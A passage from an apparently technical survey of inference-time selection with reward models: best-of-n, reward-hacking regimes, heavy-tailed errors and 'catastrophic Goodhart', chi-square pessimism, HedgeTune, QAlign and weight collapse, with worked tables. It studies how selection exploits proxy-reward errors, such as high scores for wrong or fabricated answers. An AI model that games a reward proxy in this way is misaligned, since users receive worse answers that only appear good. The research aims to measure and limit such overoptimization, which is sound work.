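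ε_RM can also exaggerate the danger, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores. In the notebook problem ε_RM is 0.27, but almost nine tenths of the squared error comes from scoring short wrong answers at 0.2 instead of 0 and right ones at 0.7 instead of 1. Neither mistake affects which answer wins. Moving those scores to 0 and to just under 1 changes no ranking and brings ε_RM down to 0.1. The uniform-coverage formula then suggests an n of about 5, where the original scores gave about 3. The true optimum is 6. With the constants dropped the close match is partly luck, but the correction is in the right direction. Anyone applying these bounds should first rescale the scores to fit the true reward as well as possible.

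### How many times the true reward can turn

A developer who has true rewards for a sample of answers can search for the best n directly. The search is much easier if the true reward has a single peak as n increases, because it can stop at the first decline.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as a method's setting, such as n, increases. They convert proxy rewards to quantiles u, so that the base model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Raising the setting must then shift probability towards higher scores, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u, and so does the derivative of the log-density with respect to the setting. Best-of-n meets both conditions. Whether the true reward turns, and in which direction, depends on whether quality rises or falls with the score at the two ends of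 the range.

| Regime | Quality at the lowest scores | Quality at the highest scores | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising or flat | Rising or flat | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falling or flat | Falling or flat | Falls |

The four regimes are a useful vocabulary, but the theorem is too strong for best-of-n, as it is for the tilted target. Its proof uses a result about counting sign changes that requires a fixed function of u, but the function in the proof contains 1/n + log u, which changes with n. The notebook problem with the very rare fourth kind of answer is again a counterexample. The accuracy of best-of-n peaks at n = 6, falls to almost nothing by n = 500, and recovers to 63 per cent at n = 1 billion. Because accuracy rises at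 both ends of this range, a smooth version of the problem would count as monotonic improvement in the table, despite the fall in between.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that holds. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u, and V_n the expected true reward of best-of-n. Then V_n is the average of Q over the winner's quantile, and one more sample changes it by

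V_{n+1} − V_n = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and quality then changes by the difference in Q between their two quantiles. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current winner is below u and the new draw is above it. This factor peaks at u = n/(n + 1), so whether another sample helps depends mostly on whether quality is rising or falling around the top 1/n of scores. Gui and colleagues use this formula to show that V_n has no more turning points than Q. If Q has a single peak, so does V_n, and the first n at which another sample fails to help is the best n overall.

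One pool of K labelled answers to a prompt is enough to estimate V_n for every n up to K. Let r_j be the true reward of the answer with the j-th lowest proxy reward. When n answers are drawn from the pool without replacement, this answer is the highest-ranked of them with probability (j−1 choose n−1)/(K choose n), so the estimate of V_n is the average of the r_j weighted by these probabilities. In practice, one averages the estimates over many prompts, and the resulting curve can have several peaks even if each prompt's curve has only one, for example when easy prompts peak at small n and hard ones at large n.

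A pool of samples cannot reliably estimate V_n for n larger than the pool. If two reward models differ only in how they treat the top share δ of answers, their values of V_n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ for rewards between 0 and 1. A flaw in the top thousandth of scores can therefore change V_n by at most 0.03 at n = 32, but by up to 0.63 at n = 1,000. This makes it unsafe to extrapolate a rising curve to larger n, even if the curve looks smooth.

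Gui and colleagues examined how common declines are in practice, using public data with 32 answers per prompt for 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. In six pairs, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than the average answer, and all six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 points at n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy from the second sample onwards, with losses between 7.6 and 17.1 points, which is the immediate-decline regime. One of the three was Nemotron-340B, so even a large reward model can fail this way. Maths, science and instruction-following tasks showed no such failures, but the data only go up to n = 32.

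The best n also depends on details unrelated to the base model, such as the reward model's input format. On MATH500, with 256 answers per problem, a reward model based on Tulu-3 8B did best at n = 64 when it received both the problem and the answer, with no clear decline afterwards. When it received only the answer, the peak moved to n = 4 and accuracy was 6 points lower by n = 256. Replacing the problem with a placeholder while keeping the usual chat format raised the peak to n = 96, so the change of format, not just the missing problem, seems to have caused much of the harm. A developer who changes the reward model's input format should measure the best n again.

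### Light and heavy tails

At very large n, best-of-n returns an answer with an extreme score. Whether that answer is good depends on whether its score is more likely due to high quality or to a large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error takes extreme values. An error distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), and a light tail otherwise. (The term has a second use. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, call the scores themselves heavy-tailed when many answers are near the maximum, and recommend caution there and best-of-n where high scores are rare.)

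A small calculation shows why the tail matters. Suppose half the answers are right, with true reward 1, half are wrong, with true reward 0, and the errors have the same density f for both. A right answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong one when its error is s, so the odds that an answer with score s is right are f(s − 1)/f(s). The next table gives the resulting probabilities for normal errors with standard deviation 1, Laplace errors with scale 1 (whose tail is exactly exponential), and Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom (whose tail is heavy).

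| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of s becomes ever less likely compared with one of s − 1 as s grows, so a higher score is always better evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the ratio is constant and further selection gains nothing. With Student-t errors, the two become almost equally likely, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for any bounded true reward with independent errors. As n grows, the true reward of best-of-n approaches its maximum under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and returns to the base model's average under heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed case, if any n beats the base model, then some finite n is best.

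Kwa and colleagues had earlier proved related results for true rewards without an upper limit. They condition on the proxy reward exceeding a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n, and let the threshold rise. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently light tail, the expected true reward grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavier than that of the true reward, the expected true reward falls back to the base model's average. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A KL penalty doesn't rule out this outcome. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a model can raise its expected proxy reward by about c by giving answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, and its KL divergence from the base model shrinks to zero as t grows.

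These results are all limits, and the true reward can approach them slowly. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the true reward had clearly declined by n = 512 when the errors followed a Student-t distribution with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at that point, although it too must eventually return to the average. Under normal errors, gains at large n are slow because the remaining shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of n. So even when light-tailed errors make a large n harmless, the improvement may not justify the extra computation.

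The assumption that errors are independent of quality matters more than the shape of the tail. If the errors in the table's normal column had twice the standard deviation for wrong answers, an answer scoring 2 would be right 67 per cent of the time, but one scoring 4 would be right only 14 per cent of the time. Extreme scores would come mostly from wrong answers because their errors are larger. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their spread depends on quality, best-of-n converges, as n grows, to the quality level where the spread is largest. If that level is bad, best-of-n ends up worse than a random draw. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

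Kwa and colleagues give a similar example for an unbounded true reward. The true reward V is normal with standard deviation 1. The proxy's error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of V, yet the highest proxy scores all go to middling answers. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected true reward as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling answers are more likely to reach a high score. The gain is still bounded, as they argue, whereas with independent errors it could grow without limit.

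El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. They find that if the two are jointly normal and the true reward has the larger variance, selection keeps raising the true reward whatever the correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, where worse answers tend to have larger errors, selection drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer when errors depend on quality.

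Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were close to normal. Scores on random strings of tokens were less clear, but consistent with a light tail. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores found none high enough to cause the catastrophic case. These results suggest that the scores have a light tail, and the errors probably do too, although nobody observed the errors directly. They provide little evidence about whether the errors are independent of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found overoptimization with ordinary reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that they are not independent. Starling-7B is also one of the reward models that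 made best-of-n worse from the second sample onwards on programming problems.

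## Selection rules that limit overoptimization

In best-of-n, n sets both the number of samples and the strength of selection, so a system with enough compute for 8,000 candidates must either select very strongly or leave most of that compute unused. The alternatives below separate the strength of selection from the number of samples. Most of them use a fixed rule for how much a high score counts, and extra samples only make the system follow that rule more exactly. The last two also change the scores.

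### A target with a chi-square penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty in the tilted target's objective with a chi-square penalty, so the target maximises

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − (γ/2) χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

where γ is the price of divergence. The solution is

π_γ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(r̂(x, y) − ν, 0) / γ

The normaliser ν makes the probabilities sum to one. (Huang and colleagues write β for γ and λ for ν.) The formula is linear in the score because the derivative of the penalty with respect to an answer's probability is γ(π/π_ref − 1). At the optimum, this derivative must equal the score minus a constant for every answer with nonzero probability.

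Answers that score below ν disappear from the target, and above ν the weight rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. In the notebook problem this works well over a wide range of γ:

| γ | ν | Right answers | $48 answers | Average draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.55 | 61% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 97% | 3% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 95% | 5% | 4.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 83% | 17% | 17 |
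| 0.005 | 0.70 | 39% | 61% | 61 |

The best KL-tilted target gave the right answer only 85 per cent of the time. At λ = 5.5, the exponential is steep enough to suppress the short wrong answers, but it also gives a $48 answer 5.2 times the weight of a right one. At γ = 0.25, the chi-square target excludes the short wrong answers altogether and gives a $48 answer only 1.6 times the weight of a right one. But a small enough γ still ruins the chi-square target, so γ still needs tuning.

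To sample from this target, the system uses rejection sampling:

1. Draw n answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the ν for which the average of max(r̂ − ν, 0) over these answers equals γ.
3. Draw up to n more answers. Accept each with probability max(r̂ − ν, 0)/(R_max − ν), where R_max is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the system accepts none, return one further draw from the base model.

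Step 2 only requires sorting the scores. If the k highest scores are the ones above ν, then ν = (their sum − nγ)/k. The algorithm starts with k = n and drops the lowest scores until all the remaining ones are above ν. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the ten candidates are five short wrong answers (0.2) and five right ones (0.7). With all ten, ν would be (4.5 − 1)/10 = 0.35, which is above 0.2, so the algorithm drops the wrong answers. With the five right answers, ν = (3.5 − 1)/5 = 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.506. The system then accepts a right answer with probability 0.4 and a $48 answer with certainty.

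### Why the loss is of order √C · ε_RM

Recall that C measures the base model's coverage of the ideal distribution π*, and that ε_RM is the reward model's root-mean-square error over the base model's answers. The loss of the exact target splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π_γ) = E_π*[r* − r̂] + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π_γ[r̂]) + E_π_γ[r̂ − r*]

The first and third parts are reward errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any distribution π is at most ε_RM times the square root of 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref). So the first part is at most √C · ε_RM. If we write C_γ for 1 + χ²(π_γ ‖ π_ref), the third part is at most √C_γ · ε_RM, which is at most (γ/2)C_γ + ε_RM²/(2γ).

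The middle part compares proxy rewards. Since π_γ maximises the penalised objective, π* can beat it on proxy reward by at most the difference in penalties, (γ/2)(C − C_γ). When we add the three parts, C_γ cancels:

J(π*) − J(π_γ) ≤ √C · ε_RM + γC/2 + ε_RM²/(2γ)

Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic because it penalizes exactly the quantity that controls how much hidden error the target could exploit. The best choice is γ = ε_RM/√C, which gives a loss of at most 2√C · ε_RM. This bound is within a constant factor of the lower limit for any method.

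Huang and colleagues show that estimating ν and using finitely many draws changes only the constants in the bound, provided n is at least of order R_max/γ, up to a logarithm. For C = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best γ requires about 320 samples and bounds the loss at 0.03. The bound for best-of-n was 0.33 at the optimal n of about 280. They also prove that any method needs at least about 1/ε_RM samples to reach the optimal rate.

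The bound doesn't contain n because the target doesn't depend on n. Once n is large enough, further samples can lower the expected true reward, but not below the guarantee. In the notebook problem with γ = 0.005, a system that falls back on best-of-n when it accepts no candidate is right about 90 per cent of the time with 10 candidates, and its accuracy declines to 39 per cent as n grows.

Nobody knows C or ε_RM for a real prompt, so a developer has to choose γ by comparing the accuracy of different values on prompts whose true rewards are known. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since a γ ten times too large or too small only triples the bound.

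### Why a KL penalty can fall short

The same proof fails for a KL penalty. The third part of the loss still depends on the chi-square divergence of the target, but the objective now penalizes only KL, which can be as small as the logarithm of that divergence or smaller. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) had shown this for training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They conclude that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting to the reward model, and they propose a chi-square version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on comparisons. The tilted target can miss the √C · ε_RM rate whatever λ we choose.

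Suppose, for example, that half the base model's answers have a score and a true reward of 0.5, nearly all the others have 0.4 for both, and one answer in 10,000 scores 1 but has a true reward of 0. Then ε_RM = 0.01, and C = 2 for a π* that always gives an answer with a true reward of 0.5. The KL target strongly favors 0.5 over 0.4 only at a large λ, but a large λ also gives the overrated answers most of the probability. At its best λ, about 8, its average true reward is 0.034 below that of π*, compared with 0.05 below for the base model and 0.004 below for the chi-square target with the recommended γ of 0.007. Making the overrated answers a hundred times rarer reduces ε_RM tenfold, but the KL target's loss at its best λ only falls to 0.019.

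The two targets also differ in how many draws rejection sampling needs. On average, this number equals the largest factor by which the target multiplies an answer's probability. For the KL target, the factor can be close to exp(λR_max), which is 485 million at λ = 20 with rewards between 0 and 1. For the chi-square target, it is at most 1 + R_max/γ, which is 21 at the corresponding value of γ = 1/20.

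The case against KL depends on how the reward errors are distributed. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, prove that soft best-of-n reaches the √C · ε_RM rate if the reward model's errors over the base model's answers follow a normal distribution. That assumption excludes the example above, where all the error comes from a few greatly overrated answers. The number of samples also remains exponential. With rewards between 0 and 1, C = 10 and ε_RM = 0.1, their condition requires about 10¹⁵ samples, compared with about 30 for pessimism, ignoring logarithmic factors. Aminian and colleagues likewise use a stricter error measure in their analysis of soft best-of-n, which ranges from the mean squared error to the largest squared error as its parameter grows. They find that soft selection helps most when the reward model is poor.

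### How pessimism performed on real models

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, on college maths and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, and on 512 problems from the competition set MATH. They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and repeatedly drew n = 8,192 of them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for reward models of four sizes.

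| Task and rule | 1.4B | 2B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimism | −0.7 | +14.3 | +24.5 | +21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | +7.6 | +25.4 | +16.2 |
| MATH, pessimism | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-n | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |

The standard errors are about 1 on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the other two, so many of these differences could be noise. Pessimism's advantage over best-of-n is clearest with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n makes results worse and pessimism leaves them roughly unchanged. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the corresponding changes are −12.1 per cent for best-of-n and +4.2 per cent for pessimism.

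The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues picked the best γ for each case but left best-of-n at n = 8,192. When they tuned n as well, the two rules performed similarly. They attribute this to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong, so average and uniform coverage coincide and best-of-n is already close to optimal. They expect larger differences where grading is finer, for example if a proof has to be correct in every step.

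This explanation works for a well-chosen n, but it can't account for best-of-n doing so well at n = 8,192, where its bound guarantees nothing unless ε_RM is below about 0.01. Their plots of scores suggest a better reason. On the GSM8K problem they examined, the strongest reward model gave its highest score to a right answer, so a very large n was safe.

Pessimism reduces the benefit of steering when the reward model is good but γ was chosen for a bad one. With Mistral-7B and the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised GSM8K accuracy by 63.7 per cent and pessimism raised it by 53.2 per cent. On MATH, the gains were 102.1 and 91.4 per cent.

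### Choosing between the two penalties for each prompt

Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, tries to avoid that cost by adjusting the rule to each prompt. It draws n candidates and picks one at random with weights

[1 + (α − 1) λ r̂]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(λ r̂), as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, it is linear in the score. The values in between correspond to Tsallis divergences, a family of penalties that includes KL at α = 1 and chi-square at α = 2.

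The system chooses α from the top K scores, with K near √n, after rescaling the scores so that the maximum possible is 1. It computes the gap between 1 and each of the top K + 1 scores, divides the (K+1)th gap by each of the other K gaps, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. This average, κ̂, is the Hill estimator of the tail. The system then sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a fixed setting, such as the median of κ̂ over many prompts.

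For example, with K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1, top five gaps of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 give κ̂ = 0.59 and α = 1.86, which makes the rule nearly linear. Gaps of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34 give κ̂ = 0.08 and α = 1.44. The rule therefore weights high scores more aggressively when they are rare.

Hsu and colleagues tested this with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-Tails was more accurate than pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. However, their formula for the linear end omits the normaliser ν, so low-scoring answers never drop out. In the notebook problem, the linear weights give at most 76 per cent accuracy at any λ, while the true chi-square target reaches 97 per cent. If their experiments used the same formula for pessimism, the missing normaliser may partly explain why pessimism plateaued early.

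A more basic limitation is that κ̂ describes only the proxy scores, not the quality of the answers. If high scores are rare because only a fabricated argument earns them, the rule selects more aggressively when it should do the opposite. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates, that it can be misleading when the scores form several clusters, and that the formula for α is a heuristic. Choosing λ well still requires true rewards, even though estimating κ₀ does not.

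### Tuning the strength on true rewards

With true rewards for a sample of answers, a developer can tune the strength of selection directly. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, does so once, before deployment:

1. Collect answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its quantile u.
3. Write the expected true reward as a function of the method's setting.
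4. Find the setting at which the derivative of that function is zero.

For best-of-n, the condition in step 4 is

∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where Q(u) is the average true reward at quantile u. For soft best-of-n, the setting is λ, and the condition is that quantile and true reward have zero covariance among the returned answers.

The true rewards may come from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request, or from a language model acting as a judge. That judge's errors then carry over to HedgeTune.

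Khalaf and colleagues also propose a new rule to tune, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. Averaging best-of-n's density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, over this random n gives the winner's quantile u the density

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

This is close to an exponential in u, the form the tilted target would take if quantiles were used as scores. When the two have the same expected quantile, their KL divergences from the base model differ by at most 0.007. Varying μ alone therefore gives almost the whole family of KL-optimal trade-offs, with an average of μ + 1 answers generated. The match doesn't extend to a target tilted by the raw scores, because quantiles don't preserve the distances between scores.

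Best-of-Poisson doesn't reduce overoptimization by itself. In the notebook problem, its accuracy peaks at 91 per cent at μ = 6.6, slightly below best-of-n's 93, and declines as μ increases further.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only in the top 5 per cent of scores. From around n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on judgements from a larger one, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. Where true reward had a peak, tuning found it. Where the proxy consistently conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no steering.

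HedgeTune assumes that the true reward has at most one turning point, which doesn't always hold. Even with a single turning point, a zero derivative can mark the lowest point of a curve that falls and then rises. Computing the expected true reward over a range of settings and choosing the setting with the highest value is safer and uses the same data. Both approaches fail if the proxy reward is flawed on answers too rare to appear in the calibration sample, or if the prompts in deployment differ from those used for calibration.

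### Spending more compute on a fixed target

Once λ is fixed, the remaining task is to sample accurately from the tilted target. QAlign, from *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a series of accept-or-reject steps like the Metropolis–Hastings test described earlier. In the simplest version, each proposal is a fresh answer from the base model, so the base probabilities cancel. The system always accepts a proposal that raises the score, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(λ × the change in score).

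Running a longer Markov chain brings QAlign's samples closer to the target distribution without increasing selection pressure. In Faria and Smith's experiments, QAlign did better than best-of-n, majority voting (which returns the most common final answer), and DPO-trained models with the same computing budget at inference.

Hsu and colleagues point out that this takes significantly more computation, since each step has to wait for the one before. The amount depends on λ. In the simple version above, a chain that has reached a $48 answer accepts a proposed right answer 22 per cent of the time at λ = 5, but only 0.25 per cent of the time at λ = 20. Running the chain longer cannot make up for a λ that is too high.

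### Combining several models

A single reward model may be too unreliable at any λ. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) give each candidate a weighted sum of scores from several models, where a score is either a reward or the log probability that a language model assigns to the answer. They then pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its sum. SLOP stands for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool. They tune the weights by gradient ascent on 200 examples with true rewards. With one reward model and the base model's weight fixed, the method is essentially HedgeTune.

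Increasing the base model's weight can help alone, because it makes rare answers less likely. If each kind of answer in the notebook problem were one exact text, squaring the base probabilities and setting λ = 10 would raise accuracy to 98 per cent. But this may also make correct answers to hard problems less likely, since those can be rare too.

The weights can also be negative. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, using an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. The base model alone answered 63.4 per cent of the questions correctly. When the reward model's accuracy was below about 40 per cent, roughly the rate of random guessing, the tuned weight became negative. A high score then counted against an answer, and the system's accuracy rose. When only non-negative weights were allowed, the system ignored the reward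 model instead.

In a second test, one of four small language models generated up to 200 answers to GSM8K problems, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. Combining the four scores generally beat best-of-n with any one of them, and improved more steadily with n. Much of the gain probably came from the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma-3-1B generated the answers, Phi-3.5-mini's score had a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own had a weight close to zero. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the answers, every method helped only slightly. A user who can run Phi-3.5-mini as a judge can also generate with it, and a single answer from it is right 81.5 per cent of the time.

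A fixed weight also can't correct for a reward model that is reliable for ordinary answers but wrong about the highest-scoring ones, unless the bad answers can be identified from one of the other scores. The weights are valid only for prompts like the calibration examples, so a new kind of task requires recalibrating them with new true rewards.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, build such an extra score without any true rewards. They start from the idea that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, and subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity:

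1. Sample answers from the base model to a set of training prompts.
2. Train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of these answers.
3. At inference, measure the predictor's squared error on each candidate. A large error marks the candidate as unfamiliar.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy reward and return the candidate with the highest result.

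The method is called caution because it reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching states that a predictor gets wrong. The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward.

Unlike a chi-square penalty, caution changes the ranking of answers. If caution lowered the scores of the long answers in the notebook problem by just over 0.3, they would rank below the right ones. Best-of-10 would then pick a right answer 99.9 per cent of the time, and increasing n would do no harm.

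Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model that had performed worst in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K prompts, but also tested it on MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a set of non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
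|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, although a loss of 1.5 points remained. Giving the penalty 60 to 80 per cent of the total weight worked best on that task. On the other two tasks the best weight was 100 per cent, which means the system ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. The developer therefore still has to choose the weight, and finding the best one requires true rewards.

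Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The low scores on MATH-500 also suggest this. Puri and colleagues measured 26.8 per cent for single answers from a smaller Llama model on that set, so many answers here probably failed because the grader couldn't find a result in the expected form. Familiarity predicts correct formatting well, but correct reasoning less well.

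The predictor must also not be too good. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's representation with about half the error of the small ones, but accuracy at n = 512 fell from 81–82 per cent to 78–80 per cent. Yu and colleagues think that a strong predictor also predicts the representations of unfamiliar answers well and so stops flagging them. Replacing the reward model's representation with that of a random network removed most of the benefit.

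Caution can't filter out a mistake that the base model makes often. The short wrong answers in the notebook problem make up half of the model's outputs, so they count as typical, and only the reward model can rule them out. On hard problems, caution is likely to make the opposite error and reject a correct solution, because that solution may be the least typical answer in the pool.

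## Recognising weight collapse

Soft best-of-n and SMC approach a fixed target only with enough samples. With too few, one or two candidates often get almost all the weight. This is called weight collapse, and it changes how errors in the reward model affect a system's output.

### Why a few weights dominate

Soft best-of-n gives each answer a weight proportional to exp(λ r̂), so adding a fixed amount to the score r̂ multiplies the weight by a fixed factor. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. At λ = 10, an answer two standard deviations above the average has about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of an average answer. At λ = 20, it has about 3,000 times the weight.

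The effective sample size (ESS) summarises this imbalance. Let w be an answer's importance weight, π_λ/π_ref. Over draws from the base model, w averages 1, because the average just adds up the target's probabilities. The average of w² is the sum of π_λ²/π_ref over all answers, which is 1 + χ²(π_λ ‖ π_ref). With N draws, Σw is therefore about N and Σw² is about N(1 + χ²), so

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ N / (1 + χ²(π_λ ‖ π_ref))

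In the notebook problem, this gives 48 per cent of N at λ = 5 and 1.3 per cent at λ = 20.

If the log-weights are normal with variance s², their mean must be −s²/2 for the weights to average 1. The average of w² is then exp(s²), and the ESS is about N·exp(−s²). If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, λ = 10 gives a variance of 4 and an ESS of about 1.8 per cent of N, or 18 for 1,000 samples. Halving λ cuts the variance to 1 and raises the ESS to about 37 per cent of N.

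The formula holds only for very large samples. When the log-weights have variance 4, most of the average of w² comes from draws whose log-weights are about four standard deviations above the mean, and only roughly one draw in 30,000 is that high. A run of 1,000 usually misses them and gives an ESS closer to 55 than to the formula's 18. Measured ESS is therefore too high just when collapse is severe.

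### How many samples a target needs

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the number of samples needed is about exp(L), where L = KL(target ‖ proposal). L is the average log-ratio of target probability to proposal probability over answers drawn from the target. If nearly all of those answers have a log-ratio close to L, each is about exp(L) times as likely under the target as under the proposal. Together they have only about exp(−L) of the proposal's probability, so it takes about exp(L) draws from the proposal to find one.

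The theorem has two halves. With n = exp(L + t) samples, the average error in estimating the target's mean of any quantity f is at most

√(E[f²]) · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log-ratio > L + t/2))

where the expectation and the probability are both under the target. With only n = exp(L − t) samples and self-normalised weights, there is a probability of at least 1 − e^(−t/2) that every draw has a log-ratio of L − t/2 or less. If log-ratios under the target cluster near L, the target hardly ever gives such answers. Soft best-of-n must nevertheless return one of them, because it has nothing else to choose from.

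The threshold is sharp only when the log-ratio clusters tightly around L, relative to the size of L. For normal log-weights, L is s²/2 and the log-ratio has standard deviation s, so s must be large. At variance 4, exp(L) is only about 7, but L and the standard deviation are both 2, and the first half of the theorem guarantees almost nothing even with 1,000 samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds. For rare-event problems, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which closes the gap between the two halves.

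The KL threshold can be far below the sample size that the chi-square divergence suggests. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example of 100 coin tosses in which the proposal coin is fair and the target coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Here exp(L) is about 3,700, while 1 + χ² is 2.8 million. The log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9, so the 3,700 could be off by a factor of about 50 in either direction. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between exp(L) and 1 + χ² has no upper limit. Chi-square determines the mean squared error, which a few enormous weights can dominate. KL averages the logarithms of the weights, so it better describes a typical run.

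### Collapse in high dimensions

Weight collapse arose in weather forecasting long before it arose in language models. A particle filter for the atmosphere weights each simulated forecast by how well it matches thousands of observations. If the d observations are independent, the log-weight is a sum of d terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal, with a standard deviation that grows like √d. As d increases, so does the ratio of the largest weight to the second largest.

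In *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) prove that the largest normalised weight tends to 1 if log n grows more slowly than the cube root of d. They assume either independent terms with similar distributions or a Gaussian model whose components have comparable variances. In the Gaussian case, they argue that the weights collapse whenever log n grows more slowly than d, so avoiding collapse requires a sample that grows exponentially with d. In their simulations, the largest weight still moved towards 1 as d rose from 10 to 50 to 100 and n rose from 316 to 17,676 to 100,000. Heavy-tailed observation errors slowed the collapse but did not prevent it.

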